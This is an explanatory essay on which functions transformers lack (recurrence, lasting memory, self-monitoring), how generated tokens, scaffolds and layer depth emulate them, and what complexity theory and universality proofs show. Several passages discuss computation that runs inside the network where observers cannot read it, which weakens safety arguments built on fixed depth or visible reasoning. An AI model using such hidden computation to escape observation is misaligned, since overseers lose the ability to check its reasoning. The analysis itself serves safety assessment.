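# How AI models acquire functions their architecture lacks, and what this means for safety arguments

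## What a transformer lacks and where the missing function can come from

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly every large language model. It passes text once through a fixed stack of layers and then predicts the next piece of text. Nothing in the design returns a result to earlier layers for further work, carries information from one session to the next, or checks an answer before producing it. Transformer models still carry out long calculations, resume projects from earlier sessions and correct their own mistakes. The text they generate, the software around them and the training that set their weights (the network's adjustable numbers) supply much of what the design lacks.

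Some arguments that an AI system is safe rely on what its architecture lacks. For example, someone might argue that the network has no memory, so it cannot carry a plan from Monday to Tuesday. This argument holds only if nothing else in the system supplies the memory. To judge arguments like this, we need to know exactly what the architecture lacks and where a substitute could come from.

### From text to the next token

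A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word and come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through the layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how each layer takes in one vector per token and, in two steps, produces one vector per token.

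The first move is attention, the only operation that carries information between tokens. From each token's vector, the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It scores token *i* against token *j* by multiplying the query of *i* with the key of *j*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. This lets the vector for "it" take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The second move is a small feed-forward network that transforms each vector separately. Both moves add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it, which keeps early results available in later layers.

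After the top layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. Software then draws one token from these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This cycle is called the decoding loop. It also produces the chain of thought, which is any intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer.

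To avoid recomputing the whole text for each new token, the software saves the keys and values that each layer has computed in a store called the KV cache. It can reuse them because the mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors of earlier ones. The cache grows with the text up to the context window, the maximum length of text the model can read at once; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical figure. The weights stay fixed after training, so even a conversation that lasts for hours does not change them.

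### The path that does not exist

Attention gives each token broad access to the past along the line of the text. Access along the depth of the network is much poorer. Number the layers from the bottom, 1 to *L*, and write *h*(*t*, ℓ) for the vector that layer ℓ produces at token *t*. The equation in *Turbo Connection* (2026) then amounts to this:

*h*(*t*, ℓ) = Layer ℓ applied to *h*(*t*, ℓ−1) and *h*(0, ℓ−1), *h*(1, ℓ−1), …, *h*(*t*−1, ℓ−1)

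Layer ℓ works from what the layer just beneath it produced, for the current token and the earlier ones, and from nothing else. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, which proposes a design with the missing path added, write the same restriction as the set of earlier states that can influence layer ℓ at token *t*:

R(*t*, ℓ) = { (*t*′, ℓ′) : *t*′ < *t*, ℓ′ < ℓ }

The second condition, ℓ′ < ℓ, causes the limitation because it lets each layer read only the results of lower layers. Suppose a network has 32 layers and layer 30 computes something useful at the ninth token. When the network processes the tenth token, only layers 31 and 32 can read that result. Layers 1 to 30 cannot, although it is already in the cache. No layer can read what layer 32 produced at the ninth token, since the cache never stores it. The software uses that output to help pick the next token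 and then discards it. Wang and colleagues call such cached results "depth-frozen". Each stays at the level where it was computed, and nothing sends it back to the first layer to pass through the whole network again.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues noted in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) that in a transformer "a submodule never looks at its own output". *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes standard attention in the same terms. Designers have kept this restriction because it makes training fast. If no layer has to wait for a deeper layer's result from an earlier token, the hardware can process all the tokens of a training text at the same time. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction speeds up only training, because a model generates text one token at a time anyway.

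Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the sampled token. The top layer's vector determines the probabilities, the software draws a token, and that token enters at the bottom as the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate how much this channel can carry in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. A choice among |V| possible tokens conveys at most log₂|V| bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 16.6 bits.

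The number changes little with vocabulary size. Recent models have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to *CSV-Decode* (2025), which puts the ceiling between 15 and 18 bits. The vector that the token replaces typically holds 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common format, even a 4,096-number vector takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times what the token can carry. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because it counts storage and a vector may not use all of it. But the 17 bits are also a maximum, and a token conveys almost no information when the next word is nearly certain.

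This can make a model fail at questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain mountain stands. The network has to find the country before it can look up the capital, and if it finds the country only in a late layer, too few layers remain to look up the capital. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues in which feeding the late result back into an earlier layer by hand corrected up to 66% of such failures. So in many of these failures the network had already found the intermediate answer, but in a layer too late for the earlier layers to use it.

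The limit applies to each step, not to the whole text. A thousand generated tokens can carry up to 17,000 bits back to the first layer, and each token gets a full pass through all the layers. Text uses this capacity inefficiently, though. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) analyzes what it takes to keep the state of a task in written notes. One bound calls for 110 to 281 bits, which would in theory fit into 7 to 17 tokens. But the shortest plain-language wording that a model still decoded reliably took about 20 tokens per component of the state. A compact code halved that, but models decoded it less reliably.

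### Three absent functions

Without a feedback path, a forward pass has no recurrence, so it cannot feed the result of a computation back into the same computation. If each step of a task depends on the one before, the model has to fit all the steps within its number of layers. Fan and colleagues tested this with a walk on a small grid. The model received 100 moves at once (one step forward, turn left, turn right) and had to give the final position. The effect of each move depends on which way the walker is facing, which depends on the moves before it. The transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a version with feedback from deep layers to shallow ones reached 100%. On a second task, tracking three variables through 100 lines of simple code, the transformer scored 33.7%, and doubling its layers from four to eight raised that only to 47.4%.

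In 2026, Tirosh and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a model had to apply a series of shuffles to five objects and name the final order out of 120 possibilities. Complexity theorists have shown that, if a standard conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for series of every length. A two-layer transformer with eight times the normal training budget could handle six shuffles but performed at chance on twelve. A network of the same depth, trained with feedback, solved series of every length up to sixteen, the longest it was trained on.

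The experimenters tested small networks and required each answer in a single pass, with nothing written down in between. The results therefore describe the network on its own and don't cover a model that can write down the position after every move.

The second thing a transformer lacks is memory that outlasts the context. It recalls text within the context window well because attention can reach any earlier token directly. The KV cache adds no lasting memory. In a standard transformer, the text fully determines the cache, so software can rebuild it from the stored tokens when a user reopens an old conversation. Beyond the window, or in a new session, the network has only its weights and the text it receives.

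Self-monitoring is harder to define. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2005) argued in a draft book chapter, *Part IV. Consciousness*, that no mind or machine can inspect what it is currently doing, and that at best it can examine records of what it did shortly before. On that view, self-monitoring requires a record of the system's recent activity and a process that reads the record and acts on it. It need not involve experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with an imaginary creature called a "zimbo", which Blackmore describes as a zombie (a being with no inner life) that has information about its own information.

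A transformer has no part built to do this. Despite the restriction on reading, higher layers can read what lower layers produced, so training could form a check in the higher layers that reacts to an error in the lower ones. The check could change the prediction, but it could not make the lower layers run again before the next token.

### Where a function can enter

Each of these functions may be absent at one level of a system and present at another, so a claim about "the model" is ambiguous unless it names the level. The base architecture is the network as designed, limited to a single forward pass with no tools and no generated text fed back. The decoding loop feeds each sampled token back in as input. The deployed system adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly, routes its outputs, and gives it tools or stored notes.

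| Function | Base architecture | Decoding loop | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | None; depth equals the number of layers | Each sampled token starts a new pass from the bottom | The scaffold feeds one run's output into the next |
| Memory beyond the context | None; weights stay fixed | None; the text lasts only as long as the window holds it | Files, notes and databases that software puts back into the context |
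| Self-monitoring | No dedicated part; upper layers can read lower ones | The model can reread its own earlier text and revise it | Test runs, second opinions from another model, automatic checks |

The functions in the table arise at different levels. Recurrence comes from the decoding loop, which every chatbot runs, so in practice hardly anyone uses a language model without it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers with a chain of thought are provably more powerful than those without. A model has memory beyond the context only if someone builds a store for it, which a company could choose not to do. Self-monitoring can arise at any level, including the base architecture, where it is hardest to detect.

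### Emulation, and two older cases

Emulation means performing a function without a component designed for it. A transformer that keeps a running total by writing it down after each step emulates recurrence. Its layers are unchanged, and the text carries the total from one step to the next. The definition doesn't require the substitute to be as fast or reliable as a purpose-built part, or to hold as much. A database attached to a deployed model is harder to classify, because someone designed it for memory, but the network was not designed around it. The model has to write useful entries and interpret them later with the same machinery it uses for any other text.

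Two philosophical arguments about human minds raised the same issue long before language models existed. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett proposed that the human stream of consciousness is the work of a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software running on another computer. Dennett's virtual machine is serial, handling one thing at a time, but it runs on a brain whose hardware is massively parallel and did not evolve for the purpose. In the passage that Real Sciences' *Evolution of consciousness* quotes, Dennett adds that this machine greatly extends the brain's powers. Dennett later wrote of thoughts passing through "a Von Neumann bottleneck of sorts", after the narrow link between processor and memory in an ordinary computer. The sampled token is a similar bottleneck in a transformer.

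One objection to the proposal, made in *Dennett recants* (2017) on the website Conscious Entities, is that simulating serial processing on parallel hardware is pointless, since for computers parallel processing is only an engineering convenience. Whatever its force against Dennett, this objection does not apply to transformers, because a single pass has a fixed depth and each further trip round the loop adds steps that the parallel hardware cannot perform in one pass. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) objects instead to the term "virtual machine", which in the strict sense requires a digitally encoded program, separate storage and a system of addresses. Emulation requires none of these. The grid walk needs only somewhere to write the current position and a way to read it back.

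In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks the address up in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook, though outside Otto's head, does for him what biological memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before opening it. Whether a notebook can really be part of a mind is disputed, but for emulation it is enough that the notebook performs the function of memory.

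Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that real cognition is only what a person can always bring along, a "Naked Mind" without props. They grant that this portable core is worth studying in its own right, but argue that reliable access matters more than portability. If the notebook is generally there when Otto needs it, it is part of what explains his behavior. They imagine a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inward, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook lists the museum there. A language model's counterpart to the naked mind is its base architecture. Predicting how a deployed system behaves also requires accounting for whatever serves as its notebook and who can write in it.

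### Four questions for any emulated function

Even if a function could be emulated, a particular system may not perform it, or may perform it poorly. Four questions help determine whether the system performs it and how well, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Can the system express it? Expressivity is what a network could compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training ever finds that setting. The answer depends on the level: two layers cannot track an endless series of shuffles in one pass, and the same two layers may do better if they can write down each result.

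2. Does training find it? Proofs about expressivity typically show that suitable weights exist. Real models get theirs from training on data, which may lead to a shortcut that works on common cases, or to nothing useful.

3. Is it reliable? A running total in text fails if one entry is wrong, and a note fails if the model does not look it up or misreads it. An emulated function can work for ten steps and break down at a hundred, so a single success or failure settles little.

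4. Can people read it? When recurrence runs through generated text, an observer can at least see what went round the loop, though the text may leave out much of what the layers computed. When the same function runs through vectors inside the network, the observer sees only the outcome.

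## Generated tokens as recurrence

Theorists have proved in detail what the decoding loop lets a transformer compute. In a single forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems that can be split into a fixed number of stages of parallel work. Each generated token adds more stages, so which problems the transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write. The proofs use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them.

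### Five classes of problem

Most of these classes describe circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single bit, with signals moving only forward. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes on unlimited parallel hardware. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better way to measure transformers than the classical hierarchy of grammars, which suits machines that move from one state to the next. A transformer, like a circuit, does many computations in parallel in a fixed number of layers.

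The classes are defined by how the resources grow with the input length *n*. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Does the input contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s odd? |
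| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log *n* | Is the formula "(true or false) and not false" true? |
| L | A computer whose working memory is proportional to log *n*, enough for a few counters | Where does a trail lead if every point has one arrow out? |
| P | A computer whose running time is polynomial | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

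Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuits can decide parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) for inputs of every length. They conjecture, but have not proved, that NC1 is larger than TC0, and much of what follows depends on this conjecture.

### Why a single pass stays within TC0

In each layer, a transformer multiplies, adds, exponentiates and divides numbers. Majority gates let a circuit count, which allows a circuit of fixed depth to multiply two numbers or sum a long list of them. Such a circuit can therefore reproduce one layer. Stacking a fixed number of layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth does not grow with the length of the text. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this limit for transformers whose numbers have about log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens, just enough to represent positions in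 the text and averages over them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power generated tokens add depends on how many there are.

What a transformer can compute in a single pass depends on the precision of its numbers. Real hardware rounds after every addition, whereas the earlier proofs summed exactly and rounded once at the end. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes rounding at every step. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text grows, a single pass is limited to AC0 and cannot decide parity for long enough inputs. With log *n* bits in fixed-point format, the TC0 limit holds. The paper leaves open the case of log-precision numbers with an exponent, as in floating-point formats. In practice, rounding affects even small integers.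 BF16, the 16-bit format that Llama 2 uses, cannot represent 257 because its next value after 256 is 258.

The limit does not seem to depend on how theorists simplify the network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed-depth transformers whose input ends in blank symbols, which provide extra room for parallel work. With either of two standard types of attention, these transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at growing precision. Making the vectors wider does not change this once each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

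The upper limits are theorems under stated assumptions, but what they rule out is partly conjecture. At constant precision, a transformer provably cannot compute parity. At logarithmic precision, the limits rule out the hardest problems in NC1 only if TC0 and NC1 differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which relies on this assumption, described it in January as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed strong lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem, with little known even for threshold circuits of depth three. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn, but whether TC0 and NC1 differ is not among the results that the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) discussed in late November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

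The theorems also concern inputs of unbounded length. When input length is capped, a shallow network can compute functions that the theorems rule out for unbounded inputs. For example, Li and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that computed parity at the lengths they tested, because 16 bits were enough to count that far.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the input is a long list of shuffles. Each shuffle is written as five numbers, which show where the cup in each new position comes from. The shuffle 3-2-1-4-5 swaps the first and third cups and turns ABCDE into CBADE. The shuffle 5-1-2-3-4 then brings the last cup to the front and gives ECBAD. The same two shuffles in the opposite order give BAECD. Because the order matters, counting how often each shuffle occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement.

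To answer in one pass, a transformer has to combine the whole list of shuffles within its fixed number of layers. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a simple fixed-depth circuit can turn any NC1 problem into a list of five-cup shuffles. If a fixed-depth transformer within TC0 could handle lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The shuffling experiment by Tirosh and colleagues relies on the conjecture that they are different. Five is the smallest number of cups for which Barrington's result holds. With four or fewer, the shuffles break down into simpler operations that amount to counting, which a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can do.

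The difficulty disappears if the model can write down the order after each shuffle, such as CBADE and then ECBAD. Each pass then needs only the latest order and the next shuffle. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the list is. Specifying one of 120 orders takes about 7 bits, so an order fits easily into a single token.

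### How the proofs work

Merrill and Sabharwal's first proof generalizes the cups. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table:

*q*ᵢ = δ(*q*ᵢ₋₁, σᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the state after *i* symbols, σᵢ is the *i*th symbol and δ is the table. For the cups, the states are the 120 orders. The sets of strings that such machines can recognize are called regular languages.

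The transformer first reads the whole input and then writes one state per token. At each step, the previous state is available as the latest input token. Attention has to fetch the matching input symbol, the fourth symbol for the fourth step. This takes care because attention computes averages, so a position counter comes out as a fraction whose denominator changes from token to token. The proof turns each of these fractions into a four-number vector of length 1, built so that the dot product of two vectors equals 1 only when the underlying numbers match. Attention can then pick out the right symbol, and the feed-forward network looks up the next state. An input of *n* symbols takes *n* + 1 tokens.

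A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, stores symbols on a tape that can be far too long to fit in one token. The second proof therefore uses one token for each step of the machine, and that token records only what changed: the new state, the symbols written and the direction in which the machine moved along the tape. Each pass adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current position, then reads the symbol there by attending to the latest token that records a write at that position.

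Li and colleagues proved a similar result for Boolean circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. They number the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, and each token is the output of one gate. The vector that marks each position in the text also holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward network computes the new one. That value might be a thousand gates deep in the circuit, but once it is written as a token, it enters at the bottom layer, and the next step can use the full depth of the network again.

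Both constructions have limitations. The circuit proof works at constant precision, but it needs a different transformer for each input length, each storing its own wiring diagram. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs use one network for all lengths, but it differs slightly from the usual design. Its attention takes a plain average over the best-matching tokens, and its layers may select part of a vector before normalizing it (rescaling it to a standard size). In the Turing machine proof, tokens also cannot attend to themselves. None of these proofs covers training.

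### Three serial tasks in the laboratory

Li and colleagues tested their predictions by training small transformers of various depths from scratch, with a new model for each task and input length. Training ran for up to a million steps, each with 64 freshly generated examples. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results first.

That comparison alone would be unfair, because the models that learned to write intermediate results also saw more information about the task during training. The researchers therefore trained a third group with what they called hints. These models had to predict the same intermediate results at the matching positions in the input, but the results were not fed back in as tokens, so the models received the extra information without the extra serial steps.

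On permutation composition (the cups problem), accuracy without a chain of thought mostly stayed around 20%, the score a model would get by guessing which of the five numbers belongs in each place. Only the models that wrote out each partial result solved the task well.

The second task, iterated squaring, starts from a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a prime, and repeats. Starting from 3 with the prime 7, the sequence runs 3, 2, 4, 2. Cryptographers base time-lock puzzles on versions of this problem with very large numbers because they believe that even unlimited parallel hardware cannot solve it much faster than squaring step by step. The experiment used numbers below 1,000, which do not meet the technical conditions for that belief. Models without a chain of thought still had difficulty learning the task, but a single layer was enough for models with a chain of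 thought.

The third task, evaluating a circuit, is among the hardest problems in P, so a fixed-depth solution would bring all of P into TC0. The chain of thought listed each gate's type, two input values and output. Models with a chain of thought beat those with hints on all three tasks, and the margin was widest when the network was shallow.

As a control, the researchers also used addition modulo 7, which a fixed-depth circuit can do in parallel. Shallow models with hints solved this up to a reasonable length, and a chain of thought helped mainly on longer inputs. The benefit thus appears where the theory predicts it. But every training example included a correct chain of intermediate results. The experiment shows that small networks can learn to use tokens as recurrence when someone designs the steps for them, but not whether a model would find such steps by itself.

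### How many tokens a problem needs

Merrill and Sabharwal bound the power of a transformer that writes *t* tokens from both sides. It can do everything that a Turing machine does in *t* steps, given their modified design. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in time proportional to about (*n* + *t*)², because each of the *n* + *t* passes looks back over at most *n* + *t* tokens. The computer also needs little memory. It has to store the *t* written tokens and some scratch space proportional to log *n*, and it can recompute everything else. These upper bounds hold for the standard design as well. They lead to three cases:

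- **Logarithmically many tokens**, which means about 20 for an input of a million, keep the transformer within L. If the usual conjectures hold, it still cannot decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- **Linearly many tokens**, in proportion to the input, are enough for every regular language, including the cups. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this is a real gain over a single pass.
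- **Polynomially many tokens** give exactly P. The one-way street problem, for example, needs about *n*² tokens with a standard search method.

Li and colleagues place models that generate a logarithmic number of tokens lower still, within AC0 at constant precision and within TC0 at logarithmic fixed-point precision. If a model writes 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible texts, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each text, it checks whether the model would have written every token given the ones before, and it keeps the answer from the one text that passes. This makes the circuit larger by a polynomial factor but only slightly deeper, so a shallow parallel circuit can still compute whatever the model computes with those 20 tokens.

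This argument also gives a lower bound on tokens. At constant precision, no fixed multiple of log *n* tokens is enough for parity, because parity lies outside AC0. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) proves a similar bound for questions with a tree structure, where the answer depends on sub-questions that may have sub-questions of their own. An example is "Among all U.S. states, which one's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" A fixed-depth transformer can answer all such questions with *n* tokens but, if TC0 and NC1 differ, not with logarithmically many. The number of tokens needed depends on the input format. The *n*-token result assumes that each item's place in the tree is marked in advance, while an earlier construction for arithmetic written with parentheses needed on the order of *n*² tokens.

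Much remains unsettled about what transformers can compute when the number of tokens they generate is between logarithmic and linear. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that many serial problems need linearly many tokens but did not prove it. For harder problems, the time bound gives a rough minimum. A transformer that generates *t* tokens can do at most about *t*² steps of work once *t* exceeds *n*, so a problem whose fastest possible algorithm takes *n*⁶ steps needs at least on the order of *n*³ tokens.

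A model that generates linearly many tokens also cannot handle every context-free language (the kind of nested structure found in most programming languages) unless a computer can parse all of these languages in roughly *n*² time. The best parsing method that Merrill and Sabharwal knew of takes time *n*^ω, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two large matrices. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4, so that method cannot reach *n*², though a different one might.

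A transformer that generates polynomially many tokens still cannot solve problems outside P. This excludes tasks such as finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other if and only if P does not equal NP. That question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson had written a week earlier that a proof felt close. In practice, the limit on tokens is much lower, since, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, running a large model a polynomial number of times probably takes too much compute.

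### More layers in place of tokens

A model can also combine a long list of shuffles without writing anything, if its depth grows a little with the length of the list. Any two neighboring shuffles can be replaced by a single shuffle with the same effect. Replacing all the neighboring pairs at once halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 shuffles to one, and twenty rounds are enough for a million. Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate any finite automaton, and Merrill and Sabharwal later showed this under weaker assumptions.

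Yehudai and colleagues use a similar method for tree-structured questions. In each layer, the model answers every sub-question whose parts already have answers by attending to those parts, and the level above can then use the results. The model answers all sub-questions on the same level at once, so a tree of depth *L* takes *L* − 1 layers, however many questions it contains. If the tree is balanced, a transformer with enough layers can answer in about log *n* parallel steps. Chain of thought needs *n* sequential steps, but it lets the same shallow network handle larger trees. Svete and colleagues extend the comparison to models that reuse the same layers. They show that, with blank symbols added, models that repeat their layers about log *n* times can solve exactly the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

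Each extra round of combining doubles the number of shuffles a network can track, so a network with dozens of layers might track far more shuffles than it has layers, without producing any text for an observer to read. This weakens any safety argument that rests on fixed depth alone. Under the conjecture, the theorems imply that the network fails at some length, but they don't give that length for any particular model. Iterated squaring may behave differently, since nobody knows a comparable way to combine its steps. A claim about what a model can do without writing out its steps therefore has to specify the task and its length as well as the number of layers.

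### Recurrent models that cannot track the cups

If a model without recurrence can emulate it, a model with recurrence might seem sure to have the function. The best-known counterexample is the state-space model, a rival to the transformer that carries a running state from each token to the next. In simplified form, the update is

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ *x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the new input, *h*ₜ is the state, and the matrices *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. This is recurrence in the plainest sense. Yet Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that common versions, including the widely used Mamba, stay within TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot track five cups through lists of every length either.

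The reason lies in the update, which is linear, so the effect of an early input on a late state is the product of all the matrices in between. In Mamba these matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state is scaled separately and never mixes with the others. Products of diagonal matrices are the same in any order, and a fixed-depth circuit can compute them all at once. The same property lets designers train these models quickly on parallel hardware. A shuffle, however, moves a cup from one place to another, so its matrix has entries off the diagonal. In the experiments, Mamba-style models and transformers needed more layers as the lists grew longer, while a simple recurrent network with a nonlinear update needed only one.

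Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal describe two small changes to the update that remove the limit. One adds a nonlinear function to each step, and the other lets the input choose a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. Full matrices require a lot of computation, so later designs use matrices that require less but still mix the numbers in the state. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi and colleagues (2024) build the matrix from reflections. Swapping two cups is a reflection, and at most four swaps produce any shuffle of five cups, so a few reflections per token are enough. Grazzi and colleagues show that such models can recognize every regular language. Peng and colleagues (2025) prove the same for RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that uses a related update and can still be trained in parallel.

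Even full recurrence does not guarantee success on other tasks. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with a fixed-size state cannot answer all tree-structured questions. The state has to grow with log *n* if the parts of the question arrive in a convenient order, and in proportion to *n* if they arrive in the worst one. A fixed-size state also cannot reproduce an arbitrarily long text, which a transformer does easily because its cache keeps every token available. The transformer tracks the cups by using that cache to look up the next shuffle in the original list at each step. A recurrent model that reads the whole list first may no longer have that shuffle in its state when it needs it. Whether a system can track the cups thus depends on what each step can compute and what it can still look up, and knowing whether the architecture diagram contains a loop is not enough to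 determine either.

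## What a model could compute and what it learns to compute

The proofs about generated tokens show that suitable weights exist, usually weights that a theorist has chosen by hand. Other proofs show that models companies have already trained can run any algorithm, given enough memory, with their weights unchanged. The most recent extends this result to networks with random weights. These proofs are of little help in predicting how a model will do on an actual task, because that depends on what it has learned, and training often fails to find procedures that a transformer could easily express.

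### An existing model as a processor

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure, so a system that imitates a universal machine can in principle run any algorithm. Universal machines can be small. The one in these proofs, U15,2, has 15 internal states and two tape symbols, so a table with 30 entries describes it completely. Each entry covers one combination of state and symbol, and either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or ends the computation.

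In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) made Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B imitate this machine. A model that reads a limited stretch of text and always picks the most likely token is equivalent to a finite automaton, so Schuurmans added an external memory, a dictionary that stores text under names. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the dictionary, fills in the current tape symbol and sends the result to the model. The model outputs the symbol to write, the move and the name of the next prompt, and the program stores these. Schuurmans restricted the program to simple pattern matching so that it could not do the computation itself.

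The proof checks every case. The model can receive only 29 different prompts, because one of the 15 states ignores the tape symbol, and it answered all 29 correctly. Other models failed, and Schuurmans could get reliable answers only to instructions of the form "if … then", not "if … then … else".

### Reading the front of a string and writing at its end

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the external memory by keeping the tape in the text. They used a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols (two, in these proofs), finds the matching rule, adds that rule's symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

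A toy version simplified from the 2024 paper shows how this can amount to a computer. The string has four letters, one of them marked with a star, as a Turing machine's head marks one place on its tape. The rules copy the first letter to the end and star the copy only if the second letter has a star.

| Step | String | Reads | Appends | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C★ D | A B | A | B C★ D A |
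| 2 | B C★ D A | B C★ | B★ | C★ D A B★ |
| 3 | C★ D A B★ | C★ D | C | D A B★ C |
| 4 | D A B★ C | D A | D | A B★ C D |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, and the star has moved from C to B. To simulate a Turing machine, the star also has to record the machine's state, and the rules have to rewrite the starred letter. A full leftward move then takes two trips around the string, or 2*n* steps for *n* symbols.

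Moving the star right takes far longer than moving it left. Each new symbol depends on an old one and its right-hand neighbor, so information travels only to the left. To reach the place on its right, the star has to go almost all the way around the string, while other markers mark where it started. This takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps. On a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 steps, compared with 200 for a leftward move.

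A few rules append two symbols instead of one, which lengthens the string when the machine runs out of tape. Without them, the system could use only the space its input takes up, so it would not be universal.

U15,2 becomes 2,027 rules over 262 symbols when translated into a Lag system. Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules into a system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. With randomness switched off, the model gave the right output for every rule. Because its input at each step is only the system prompt and two symbols, this finite test covers computations of any length.

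In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. They first verified it on a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nobody could check the result after Google retired that version, so they repeated the proof on a Llama 4 model, whose weights are public. An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

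They then replaced the trained model with small networks with fixed random weights. These networks cannot follow a written prompt, so the researchers trained a codebook, consisting of an encoder network and a decoder, to go with them. The encoder turns each symbol into a vector, the random network processes the vectors of two symbols, and the decoder turns the output back into a symbol. The researchers tried three architectures, including attention and recurrent networks, with 30 sets of random weights. Every run succeeded with vectors of 64 numbers.

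### What universality leaves open

If random networks can be computationally universal, we cannot use universality to tell a capable model from a useless one. Schuurmans and colleagues had already shown that even a 4-gram model can be universal. A 4-gram model is a table that lists which token follows each sequence of three tokens, and it uses no neural network.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easily people can direct its computational power with ordinary language, but does not give the model that power. They argue that because some prompt exists for every computable behavior, a model's failure at a task is in principle a failure of prompting.

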